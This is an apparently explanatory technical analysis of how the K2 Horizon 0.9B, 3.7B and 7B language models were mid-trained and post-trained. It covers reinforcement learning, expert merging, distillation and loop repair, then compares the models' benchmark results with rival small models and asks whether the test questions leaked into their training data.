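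A model's benchmark scores can fall suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. This happened during the 3.7B model's mid-training, with no spike in the loss. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by about 15. By the next checkpoint that the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. Results from a single intermediate checkpoint may therefore be unrepresentative.

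### Mid-training and longer contexts

The team ran mid-training in these stages:

| Model | Stage | Passage length | Tokens | RoPE base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B and 7B | 1 | 32K | 1.10 trillion | 1 million |
| 3.7B and 7B | 2 | 128K | 0.50 trillion | 10 million |
| 3.7B and 7B | 3 | 512K | 0.11 trillion | 10 million |
| 3.7B and 7B | 4 | 512K | 0.20 trillion | 10 million |
| 0.9B | 1 | 40K | 0.39 trillion | 1 million |
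| 0.9B | 2 | 128K | 0.20 trillion | 1 million |

The RoPE base sets how quickly the angles that encode a token's position change along the text. With a larger base, many of these angles change more slowly, so the model can still tell positions apart over long distances. The base was 500,000 in pre-training.

For the 3.7B and 7B, the learning rate returned to its peak at the start of stage 1, fell to a tenth of that peak during the stage and stayed there. The 0.9B had a lower peak in each stage and ended each stage at 1% of that stage's peak. The team stopped at 128K for the 0.9B to keep its memory use low enough for phones.

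It is not entirely clear how the 0.9B model reaches a context length of 128K tokens. The team trained it on passages of that length and, in describing mid-training, mentions only the RoPE base. But IFM's model card and vLLM's guide both give YaRN as the way to reach 128K, so users should keep YaRN on.

Mid-training also included training data for agents, which many developers leave to post-training. Much of it comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects, usually with a description and discussion. For one set of 14.6 million documents, a large Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, took real pull requests and wrote the thoughts a developer might have had before each change, while all the code in the documents is real. Another set contains 2.3 million records of the same model working as a coding agent on tasks derived from pull requests, including its commands and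 their results.

In all of these records, the project was in a folder called /workspace, a flaw the team noticed only later. The trained model kept looking for that folder even when the project was somewhere else, and its success rate fell by 40% in tests where the task did not name the folder. From stage 4 on, the team used records with varied folder names.

To make training examples from long documents, the team had a teacher model write and answer a question using only a few short passages. Each example then included the whole document, so the student model had to find the right passages itself. The team allowed only questions whose answers would not change when the rest of the document was added, which ruled out questions that required counting or listing everything of a certain kind. This produced 6.48 million examples, but only about 120,000 were longer than 128K tokens, because good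 documents of that length are rare.

By the end of mid-training, the two larger models already had most of their final ability in contest mathematics. The 3.7B solved 88.2% of the AIME 2026 problems and the 7B solved 87.6%, each within three points of its final score. The 0.9B solved only 12.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25%, the 0.9B scored 44.4%, compared with 80.7% for the 3.7B and 83.3% for the 7B.

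### How well the 7B uses a long context

A model can accept a long text without using all of it well. To measure this, the K2 Team ran RULER, a set of artificial tasks in which a model has to find or combine pieces of information placed in a long text. These are the average scores after two stages of mid-training, in per cent:

| Model and stage | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
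| 7B, after stage 2 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 | – |
| 7B, after stage 3 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| 375B, after stage 3 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 90.7 |

The 7B model is reliable up to about 32K tokens, but its accuracy drops quickly beyond that. After stage 3, its error rate was about 5% at 4K and 23% at 128K. The 375B model's accuracy also drops, but it does about as well at 128K as the 7B does at 32K. Stage 3, the first with passages of 512K tokens, hardly changed the 7B's scores at the lengths the team had already tested.

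The RULER scores stop at 128K, a quarter of the 7B's context window. They were measured before stage 4 and post-training, so the released model could be better or worse. The team gives no RULER scores for the 3.7B or the 0.9B.

Other tests give little evidence of how the models perform beyond 128K tokens. In the SWE-bench Verified runs, the 3.7B and 7B could use up to 256K tokens, but the scores do not show how they did on the longest attempts. IFM's command for running the 7B with vLLM limits the context to 131,072 tokens. The 3.7B and 7B trained at a length of 512K tokens and can accept inputs that long, but no published scores show how well they use the last three quarters of that window. Anyone who needs more than 128K tokens would be wise to test the model on their own documents first.

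## Post-training: reinforcement learning, merging and the repair of looping

In contest mathematics, post-training mattered far more for the 0.9B than for the two larger models. It raised the 0.9B's score on AIME 2026 to 48.5%, about four times what it had been after mid-training, while the 3.7B and 7B were already close to their final scores. For those two, the main aim was better performance on long agentic tasks. The K2 Team used two different sequences of steps:

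| Step | 3.7B and 7B | 0.9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning on maths | Reinforcement learning on maths, coding, maths and coding again |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on coding, starting from the maths-trained model | Separate experts for instruction following and science, both starting from the last coding checkpoint |
| 3 | Merging of the experts | Merging by task arithmetic |
| 4 | Supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
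| 5 | Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), to stop looping | – |
| Logged time | 13.2 days (3.7B), 14.1 days (7B) | 3.6 days |

The logged times leave out FTPO and the 0.9B's first round of maths, so the real totals are somewhat longer. Where experts trained in parallel, the totals include only the longest chain of stages. The times are also a poor guide to cost because they don't reflect how many processors each run used. The 375B's post-training took 13.3 days, less than the 7B's, but almost certainly used far more hardware.

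The 32B and 36B-A4B models were fine-tuned directly after mid-training, without reinforcement learning. Comparing their released versions with the 3.7B and 7B models therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

An expert here is a copy of the model that the team trained by reinforcement learning on one subject. Training on all subjects together would let skills carry over between them, but fast progress in one subject can harm the others, and faults can spread. The team chose separate experts for its first attempt at agentic post-training because they were easier to study and different groups could train them on different clusters.

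For the 3.7B and 7B models, the K2 Team names only maths and coding as training subjects. It found that coding training worked better from a maths-trained checkpoint than from the mid-trained model, but gives no scores for the comparison. Its account of the small models' post-training also omits the tasks, the number of attempts at each and the learning rates. The training logs are public, so other researchers may be able to recover some of these settings.

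### Learning from groups of attempts

The team's reinforcement learning is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker scores each attempt. GRPO then compares each score r_i with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The result, A_i, is called the advantage. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The rarer outcome always gets the stronger adjustment, so if six attempts had been right, the advantage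 would be 0.58 for each right attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one.

The team discards a group if all eight attempts earn the same score, because there is nothing to compare. A model therefore learns only from tasks that it solves some of the time. For the 375B model's reasoning expert, the team dropped tasks that the model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts and kept 7,500 of the hardest. The same selection would probably work poorly for the 0.9B model, because it would fail most of those tasks every time.

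Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tasks:

L = −(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} A_i log π(o_{i,t})

Here G is the number of attempts, T_i is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt i, excluding text from tools, and π(o_{i,t}) is the probability the model gives to the t-th of those tokens. The factor ρ corrects for the use of a slightly older copy of the model to write the attempts. It is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy, capped at 2. Dividing by T_i gives every attempt the same total weight, regardless of length.

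### Entropy collapse in the 0.9B

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives only 0.08 bits. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful choices more likely. In an entropy collapse, entropy falls so far that the model's attempts at a task are nearly identical. The attempts then mostly succeed or fail together, so GRPO has little to compare, and the model rarely tries an approach that might work better.

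The 0.9B model's performance got worse when the K2 Team applied its maths recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint. The team then alternated rounds of maths and coding. After a round of coding, the model's maths could improve again.

The team does not explain why this worked. Coding may have loosened habits the model formed in maths by rewarding different choices. Its attempts at maths problems would then vary more, and more groups would contain both right and wrong answers. Some of what it learned in coding, such as working through a procedure step by step, may also have helped with maths directly. But shorter rounds of maths might have been enough by themselves, if each ended before entropy fell too far.

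Measurements of entropy before and after each round would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the team's account of the problem includes none. The account also includes no comparison between alternation and an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping probabilities spread out, which the team used for two of the 375B model's experts.

### Merging the experts

Task arithmetic, the method used for the 0.9B, adds up the changes that each expert made to a shared starting point:

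θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

For the 0.9B model, θ₀ would be the weights of the last coding checkpoint, θ₁ those of the instruction-following expert and θ₂ those of the science expert. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each expert's change to keep. If a weight starts at 0.50 and is 0.53 in one expert and 0.49 in the other, keeping both changes in full gives 0.52. With both factors at one half, the result is 0.51, the average of the two experts. The team does not report the values it used for the factors.

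Merging needs no further training, but it can lose part of what an expert learned when two experts change the same weights in opposite directions. For the 375B, the team used two more elaborate methods to limit such losses:

- RAM averages each weight's change only over the experts that changed it. If one of three experts raises a weight by 0.03 and the others leave it alone, a plain average keeps 0.01 of the change and RAM keeps all of it.
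- ISO-merger splits each weight matrix into directions and strengths. It keeps the original strengths and combines only the experts' changes in direction, with an adjustment for changes that overlap.

In the 375B, the team used ISO-merger for the matrices that process every token, because all the experts change those matrices. Nearly all matrices in a dense model process every token, which would favour ISO-merger for the 3.7B and 7B, but the team does not say which method it used for those two models.

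The published evidence on how well merging works also comes from the 375B, and it is mixed. On τ³-Banking, the 375B's score rose from 11.0% before reinforcement learning to 24.0% in the tool-use expert, then fell to 19.5% in the merged model. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the merged model scored 68.1%, above the search expert's 62.5%.

Merging the maths and coding experts is complicated because the coding expert starts from the maths expert and so already contains all of its changes. A plain average would keep the maths changes in full but only half of what coding added, and task arithmetic with both factors at 1 would count the maths changes twice. The 0.9B does not have this problem because both experts in its merge start from a model already trained on maths and coding.

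### Fine-tuning the 3.7B and 7B

The merged 3.7B and 7B models went through supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens, more than the last stage of mid-training used. Two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, generated most of the tasks and the demonstrations of how to do them.

For the first 200 billion tokens, the K2 Team kept the learning rate constant and trained the models on every demonstration, including failed ones. For the last 50 billion, the team lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak and reused only the successful demonstrations. This order lets the models learn from sound steps in failed attempts but finish training on successful ones.

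This fine-tuning stage was meant to close gaps found in testing. It raised the 375B model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score more than reinforcement learning had. The score was 37.8% after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% after fine-tuning.

Part of that gain came from practice with Terminus-2, the harness for this benchmark. Terminus-2 keeps a live terminal session open, so a command can hang and the agent has to decide whether to wait. Neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning had included records from this harness. In the fine-tuning records, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged terminal output. It did not wait in any of the 446 such turns in the terminal records from the last stage of mid-training.

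The 3.7B and 7B models followed the same fine-tuning recipe, so their training data probably included Terminus-2 records too. If so, their Terminal-Bench scores partly reflect training on the harness that rival models may not have had.

### On-policy distillation for the 0.9B

Supervised fine-tuning, which the 0.9B skipped, gives a student model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the student learns from text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token at each point. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

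L = Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

The inner sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v at position t. The loss is zero when these probabilities match at every position. If the student gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss at that position is 0.31, using natural logarithms. The loss is especially high when the student gives a high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher. Distillation provides a correction at every token, instead of the single score for a whole attempt that reinforcement learning provides.

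The K2 Team does not give the exact loss it used. According to IFM's model card, the teachers covered three areas: maths and code, science and related subjects, and instruction following. These areas match the last coding checkpoint and the two experts trained from it, so the teachers were probably versions of the 0.9B. This is also more likely because comparing probabilities token by token is simple only if student and teacher share a vocabulary, and no other K2 Horizon model has the 0.9B's.

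If that is right, distillation restored skills that the merge had weakened, rather than adding knowledge from a larger model. It would have done this by training the merged model to match each expert in that expert's own subject. For the 375B, the team combined the experts by merging instead of distillation.

### Why small models loop

The K2 Team says that extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to looping, but does not explain how.

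Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes three causes of looping that work together. A model stuck on a hard problem tends to fall back on common words such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", which can restart the reasoning it has just finished. Each repetition then makes the next more likely, until the model is almost certain to repeat itself. Finally, software that always or nearly always picks the most likely token gives the model little chance to break out of the loop.

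A loop is also more likely to start in a longer output. If a model had a 0.1% chance of falling into a loop in every 1,000 tokens and never escaped, about 0.8% of its 8,000-token answers would end in a loop. At 100,000 tokens the share would be 9.5%, and at 500,000, the budget for some of the K2 Team's maths tests, it would be 39%.

The way the team scored long attempts may have made the looping worse. When an attempt ran out of tokens, its score still counted towards the group's average, but training did not make the tokens in that attempt less likely, because the team wanted to avoid penalising the model for using all its tokens. If the small models trained under the same rule, an attempt that looped until it ran out of tokens received no direct penalty.

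The 375B's results on a related problem fit this explanation. After mid-training, it got stuck repeating interrupt or exit commands in 12.9% of Terminal-Bench attempts. Reinforcement learning and merging lowered the share only to 11.6%, while fine-tuning brought it below 1%. The 3.7B and 7B still looped enough after fine-tuning that the team added another stage.

### What FTPO changes

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to stop models from overusing certain phrases. FTPO changes the model's token probabilities at the point where an unwanted phrase begins. Each training example contains the text up to that point, one rejected token and several acceptable alternatives.

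Liquid AI adapted the method to loops. Its software has a model answer difficult maths and coding questions and looks for any passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token, and up to 20 other tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at that point become the alternatives. Liquid AI also limits how often the same word can be rejected, because suppressing a word like "Wait" too strongly harms the model's reasoning.

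The K2 Team likewise took its examples from the models' own looping outputs, but does not report how it detected the loops or how many examples it collected.

FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The loss has three parts:

L = L_preference + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_rest

The first part pushes the alternatives above the rejected token by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 2, "Wait" has a logit of 6 and an alternative has 5. Training raises the alternative's logit and lowers that of "Wait". The push weakens once the alternative overtakes "Wait" and stops when the alternative is 2 higher.

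The second part limits how far these logits can move, without penalizing small changes. The third keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values. Using logits makes this separation possible. Probabilities must add up to 1, so changing a few of them also changes the rest.

The changes still have side effects, because the same weights also shape the rest of the model's output. In Paech and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemma-3-12B, FTPO removed 83–92% of the unwanted phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct Preference Optimization, a common alternative, removed 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points.

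The best evidence on repairing loops comes from Liquid AI's own experiments. On an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B, the share of answers that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, tested with software that always picked the most likely token, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models. But training for too long often created new loops, and a second round sometimes helped because removing the first triggers had exposed others.

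Qwen3.5-4B is also one of the models that IFM compares with the 3.7B, so some of the 3.7B's lead over it may come from a repair that anyone could apply to Qwen3.5-4B too.

### How well the repair worked

The K2 Team reports that FTPO "almost entirely removes runaway generations" without changing standard benchmark scores. In describing this stage, the team gives no loop rates from before and after FTPO, so the available evidence comes from benchmark scores.

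The clearest sign that the repair had an effect is that the 7B's Terminal-Bench score is 5.5 points higher in the technical report than in IFM's early model card. The launch version of the 7B probably hadn't been repaired, since a community conversion of it has "Checkpoint_0002500" in its metadata and the 7B's fine-tuning ended at step 2,500.

If both scores come from three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the gain amounts to about 15 more successes in 267 attempts. Less looping plausibly caused it, since one runaway response can use up the time for a whole task. But whatever raised the 7B's HMMT, SciCode and SWE-bench Verified scores over the same period may also have contributed. The HLE gain of less than a point is small enough to be chance.

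The claim that other benchmarks stayed flat is harder to check. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), the model card for an add-on that speeds up the 7B, lists more scores from around the launch: 77.1% on GPQA Diamond, 90.7% on AIME 2025 and 86.3% on AIME 2026. The later scores are 75.6% on GPQA Diamond, 90.3% on AIME 2025 (from LLM Reference) and 90.2% on AIME 2026. There is no general decline, but the later scores may still come from the unrepaired weights, in which case they can't be used to judge the repair's side effects. A direct test would run both checkpoints on the same questions with the same settings and count the loops.

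Such a test could also vary the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. In Liquid AI's experiments, a high temperature reduced looping before the repair but lowered scores after it. IFM's launch card recommends a temperature of 1.0 for the 7B, but a lower one might suit the repaired version better.

The 0.9B did not go through FTPO, and IFM recommends a temperature of 0.6 for it. Liquid AI still found significant looping at 0.67 in the models it tested. The 0.9B may also loop on long problems, so it makes sense to watch for repetition and stop the output when it starts, especially on a phone, where a loop wastes time and battery.

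## The 7B and 3.7B beside other small open models

The 7B and 3.7B models are strongest on agentic tasks, where they lead other small open models by wide margins. On graduate-level science questions they trail Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, and on contest-style programming problems they are level with IBM's Granite 4.2 or behind it. The K2 Team reports these scores for the 7B and its rivals, in per cent, with the best in each row in bold:

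| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.2-8B | Gemma 4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | **72.4** | 50.8 | 47.7 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | **44.6** | 29.2 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| τ³-Banking | **25.8** | 7.0 | 7.6 | – |
| BFCL v4 | **67.0** | 65.7 | 48.4 | 60.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 72.7 | 65.6 | **73.2** | 72.0 |
| SciCode | 33.6 | 27.5 | 30.4 | **38.2** |
| HLE | **19.5** | 14.9 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
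| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | **80.6** | 63.1 | 75.3 |
| AA-LCR | **68.0** | 65.3 | 43.3 | 61.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.2 | 88.0 | **90.6** | 79.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | **77.8** | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.1 |

The 7B ranks first on seven of these 11 tests and second on the other four. Its largest lead is on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes 108 more of the 500 faults than Qwen3.5-9B does.

Gemma 4-12B solves almost as many LiveCodeBench problems as the 7B but repairs fewer than half as many faults on SWE-bench, so better programming alone does not explain the 7B's lead. A LiveCodeBench problem requires one self-contained program, while a SWE-bench task requires the model to navigate a large project, change the right files and test the result.

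The 3.7B shows much the same pattern:

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 3.7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Granite 4.2-3B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | G9v3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | **65.6** | 41.2 | 32.2 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | **39.7** | 25.8 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| τ³-Banking | **17.7** | 6.8 | 5.6 | – | – |
| BFCL v4 | **64.6** | 55.7 | 50.8 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.5 | 55.8 | **69.7** | 59.9 | 49.1 |
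| SciCode | **25.8** | 16.1 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| HLE | **14.0** | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | **77.1** | 55.9 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| AA-LCR | 58.0 | **61.0** | 24.3 | 17.3 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2026 | **90.8** | 85.7 | 80.2 | 54.2 | 59.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | **75.2** | 61.6 | 57.2 | 34.7 | 34.1 |

Nemotron 3 Nano comes from Nvidia. In its results tables, the K2 Team doesn't name the developer of G9v3-3B or of the larger G9v3 model that it compares with the 36B-A4B. The missing names make little difference to the ranking, because G9v3-3B never places higher than third.

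The 3.7B also does well against larger models. It beats Qwen3.5-9B on five of the 11 tests, including SWE-bench Verified, where it leads by almost 15 points, and is within two points of it on another four. It is well behind only on GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR.

On Terminal-Bench, the 7B scores about the same as two much larger models that the K2 Team lists elsewhere, Gemma 4-31B (43.4%) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (44.9%). But the newer Qwen3.8-27B scores far higher than any K2 Horizon model of up to 36 billion parameters, with 79.8% on Terminal-Bench and 48.0% on τ³-Banking.

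### Which gaps are large enough to matter

Some of these differences are too small to rank the models, but chance cannot explain the leads of 22 and 24 points on SWE-bench Verified. A score of about 72% on its 500 tasks has a standard error of two percentage points. The leads on Terminal-Bench are less certain because it has only 89 tasks, but they still amount to 12 to 14 tasks for each model.

On LiveCodeBench, the 7B, Gemma 4-12B and Granite 4.2-8B are effectively tied. The 7B and Granite are also effectively tied on AIME 2026, where the 0.4-point gap is about an eighth of one problem. AA-LCR has 100 questions, and the K2 Team ran each once, which gives a standard error of nearly five points. Neither the 7B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B nor the 3.7B's deficit to Qwen3.5-4B on that test is strong evidence of a real difference.

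On GPQA Diamond, the 7B trails Qwen by 5.0 points and the 3.7B by 8.2, or about 10 and 16 of the 198 questions. The 7B's deficit could partly be luck, but Qwen also leads on other tests of knowledge. After mid-training, the 7B scored 75.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 82.3% for the finished Qwen3.5-9B. The 3.7B scored 73.0%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. The K2 Team's final comparison omits MMLU-Pro, so it understates Qwen's lead in general knowledge.

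### What post-training changed

For the 7B, the K2 Team's tests of compressed weights include a baseline run of the finished model at full precision. Six of the benchmarks in that run also appear in the mid-training results, with the same number of attempts per question wherever the team gives one:

| Benchmark | 7B after mid-training | 7B after post-training | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
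| GSM8K | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| MBPP | 91.0 | 89.2 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.7 | 73.6 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 88.2 | 83.7 | 88.4 |

IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and this version counts a response only if it obeys all of them. The 7B had been level with Qwen3.5-9B on this test but fell almost five points behind. It also lost about two points on MMLU-Pro and on MBPP's programming exercises, but improved on contest mathematics.

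Small losses of this kind are common when a model trains for a long time on a narrower range of tasks. Reinforcement learning for the two models focused on maths and coding, and much of the later fine-tuning data was long agentic tasks. For the 375B, by contrast, the team trained a separate expert in following instructions.

The size of the losses is uncertain because the baseline run limited the 7B to 65,536 tokens, and the limit in the mid-training tests is unclear. On GPQA Diamond, the finished 7B scored 75.6% with a limit of 256K tokens and a different prompt, slightly more than after mid-training. The 3.7B fell from 73.3% to 68.9% even though its final test allowed 256K tokens, so cut-off answers are less likely to explain its decline.

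These results cover only the general tests. The team gives no mid-training scores for the 3.7B or 7B on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench or τ³-Banking, where post-training probably helped most. It has published the checkpoints from both stages, so anyone with enough computing power can measure the gain.

### Test settings and output budgets

The K2 Team ran the 3.7B and 7B with the following settings. Except on BFCL, the temperature was 1.0.

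| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Not given | 256K context, no step limit | mini-SWE-agent harness, no internet |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 3 | 256K context, 250 turns, 2 hours | Terminus-2 harness |
| BFCL v4 | Not given | 8,192 tokens per turn | Temperature 0.01, live web search |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 4 | 500K output tokens | Tests run the program |
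| SciCode | 3 | Not given | – |
| HLE | 1 | 256K tokens | GPT-5.5 judges the exact-answer items |
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 256K tokens | Multiple-choice prompt |
| AA-LCR | 1 | 32K output tokens | GLM-5.2 judges the answers |
| AIME 2026 | 32 | 500K tokens | Software compares the answers |
| HMMT February 2026 | 16 | 256K tokens | Software compares the answers |

A laptop generating 20 tokens a second would need almost seven hours to use the full budget of 500K tokens on one problem. The large budget could also distort the comparison if the other models had smaller ones, and the K2 Team does not list the budgets for those models.

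On AIME, however, the larger token limit seems to have made no difference. The 7B scored 90.5% with a limit of 65,536 tokens and 90.2% with 500K, so the smaller limit should give about the same result on similar problems. There is no such pair of scores for LiveCodeBench or HMMT.

Other details of the setup can shift a score by several points. The finished 7B scored 89.2% on MBPP in the baseline run but 84.1% with the Uno add-on, which should not change the quality of its answers, so the two tests probably differed in their prompts or limits. A lead of two or three points over a rival that someone else tested under a different setup is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

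The team also has scores for the 7B on tests that lack results for the three main rivals. The model scored 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 95.2% on the programming exercises of HumanEval. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it scored 90.1% on telecom cases and 67.1% on retail cases. The first three scores are close to the maximum, so they would be of little use for comparing good models.

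The 7B's score of 59.0% on BrowseComp, a web-research test, also has no direct comparison. Its harness discarded earlier tool results whenever the context reached 95,000 tokens, which let the model search for longer than its context would otherwise allow. IFM originally listed this score beside those of much larger models, such as GPT-5 with 54.9%, but noted that their harnesses may have differed.

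### Where the rivals' scores come from

The fairness of the comparison also depends on who tested the other models. According to *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, IFM's model card for a compressed version of the 375B, IFM used rival models' scores from Artificial Analysis where available and otherwise ran the tests itself. Artificial Analysis is a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models. IFM probably chose rival scores the same way for the small models, since it tested them on several of the same benchmarks.

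If so, the rivals' scores on Terminal-Bench, τ³-Banking, SciCode, HLE, GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR mostly come from an outside company. The K2 Team used the Artificial Analysis setup for its own models on these six tests, but the same setup can give different results on different machines. Terminal-Bench, for instance, has a time limit, so a model on faster hardware can do more before time runs out.

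The Artificial Analysis index does not include SWE-bench Verified, BFCL, LiveCodeBench, AIME or HMMT. The competitors' scores used to calculate the 7B and 3.7B models' largest lead therefore probably come from IFM's own runs or from the competitors.

One check on how IFM treats its rivals is possible. The K2 Team tested the Qwen3.5 models with its own software for the mid-training comparison, and two of those benchmarks appear again in the final one:

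| | Qwen3.5-9B, team's own test | Qwen3.5-9B, final comparison | Qwen3.5-4B, team's own test | Qwen3.5-4B, final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 80.5 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 85.7 |

The 9B's scores in the final comparison match the team's own almost exactly. The 4B's scores there are clearly higher than the team's own, which makes the 3.7B look worse. On these two tests, at least, the team did not choose the figures that suited it best.

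There is no such check for SWE-bench Verified, and some of the rivals' scores there may reflect trouble with the harness. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B solves 59.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems but repairs only nine of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified. It may be failing to issue commands in the required form, or it may be losing track over many steps, which would be a real weakness. Checking its logs would distinguish between the two.

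### How much the harness helps on Terminal-Bench

Terminus-2, the harness for Terminal-Bench, requires each response to contain the next commands as a JSON object. If it cannot parse a response, it prompts the model to try again, which uses up a turn.

The 375B averaged 3.26 rejections per attempt after reinforcement learning and merging, but 0.11 after fine-tuning on records from this harness. Better handling of the format therefore explains part of the jump in its Terminal-Bench score at that stage, and the 3.7B and 7B probably benefited in the same way.

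The two models have less of this advantage on SWE-bench Verified. The team recorded the 2.3 million coding-agent attempts in the mid-training data with OpenCode, but the models also did well in mini-SWE-agent, a different harness that runs each command separately instead of keeping a terminal session open. Practice with one command format is therefore unlikely to explain their lead on this benchmark, although the later fine-tuning data may have included other harnesses.

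The 7B's launch score on Terminal-Bench may have come from the baseline run, which limited the context to 64K tokens. IFM listed 39.1% at launch, the same score the model got in that run, and the τ³-Banking scores from the two sources also match, at 25.8%.

In that case, the rise to 44.6% in the technical report may be partly due to the larger context of 256K tokens, and not only to the later checkpoint, which was trained to reduce looping. The ranking is the same either way, because even 39.1% is almost ten points above Qwen3.5-9B's score. The team used the later checkpoints of both models on one other test, HLE, where the 7B already led before the update.

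### Whether the models trained on the test questions

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions or the answers. To reduce this risk, the K2 Team scanned its data with a modified version of a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. The scan works as follows:

1. The tool splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage of text.
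2. It builds an index of every sequence of eight tokens in these items.
3. When a training document contains one of the sequences, the tool extends the match token by token to see how far the overlap goes.
4. It scores the overlap. A rare sequence raises the score more than a common one does, and a short item needs a closer match than a long one.
5. The team deletes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

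The scan found little overlap, with matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The team's main count includes 88,625 deleted documents, and two datasets whose cleaning finished later add 8,462. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for about 85% of the matches in the main count. The team acknowledges that the method finds near-exact copies but misses paraphrased or translated questions.

The more serious limitation is that the team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches for only 18, which it describes as the ones it reports results on. But only one of the 11 tests used to compare the small models, GPQA Diamond, is among the 18, and the scan found no matches for it. The list includes AIME 2025 but not AIME 2026, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, HLE, BFCL, τ³-Banking, AA-LCR or HMMT.

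The timing of AIME and HMMT 2026 somewhat reduces the risk that their questions were in the training data. The contests took place in February 2026, after the team had used its main collection of maths problems for K2-V2, which came out in December 2025. Data the team collected later could still have included the questions.

### SWE-bench and the pull-request data

The risk is greatest for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from pull requests to 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django. For each task, the model receives the project's code from before the fix and the bug report. The K2 Team's largest source of coding-agent data is also GitHub pull requests.

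The team kept a pull request if it met these conditions:

- The project had accepted it into its main branch.
- Its description was longer than ten characters and referred to no more than one numbered issue.
- It changed between one and 15 files.
- It was not just an update of a dependency or version number.

A typical SWE-bench task fits this description well, because it starts from an accepted pull request that fixes one reported bug. For reinforcement learning, the team also excluded documentation-only changes, changes made by bots, and GitHub projects with fewer than six stars. None of these rules would remove the well-known projects in SWE-bench. In describing the filters, the team does not mention excluding those projects or the 500 tasks.

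One set of training documents combines real code changes with a model-written account of the developer's thoughts. Its texts include both the files before the change and the change itself, so if a SWE-bench pull request is in the set, the model was trained on the correct repair. The team drew the set from about 21 million pull requests made between 2020 and 2024, and many SWE-bench tasks date from those years.

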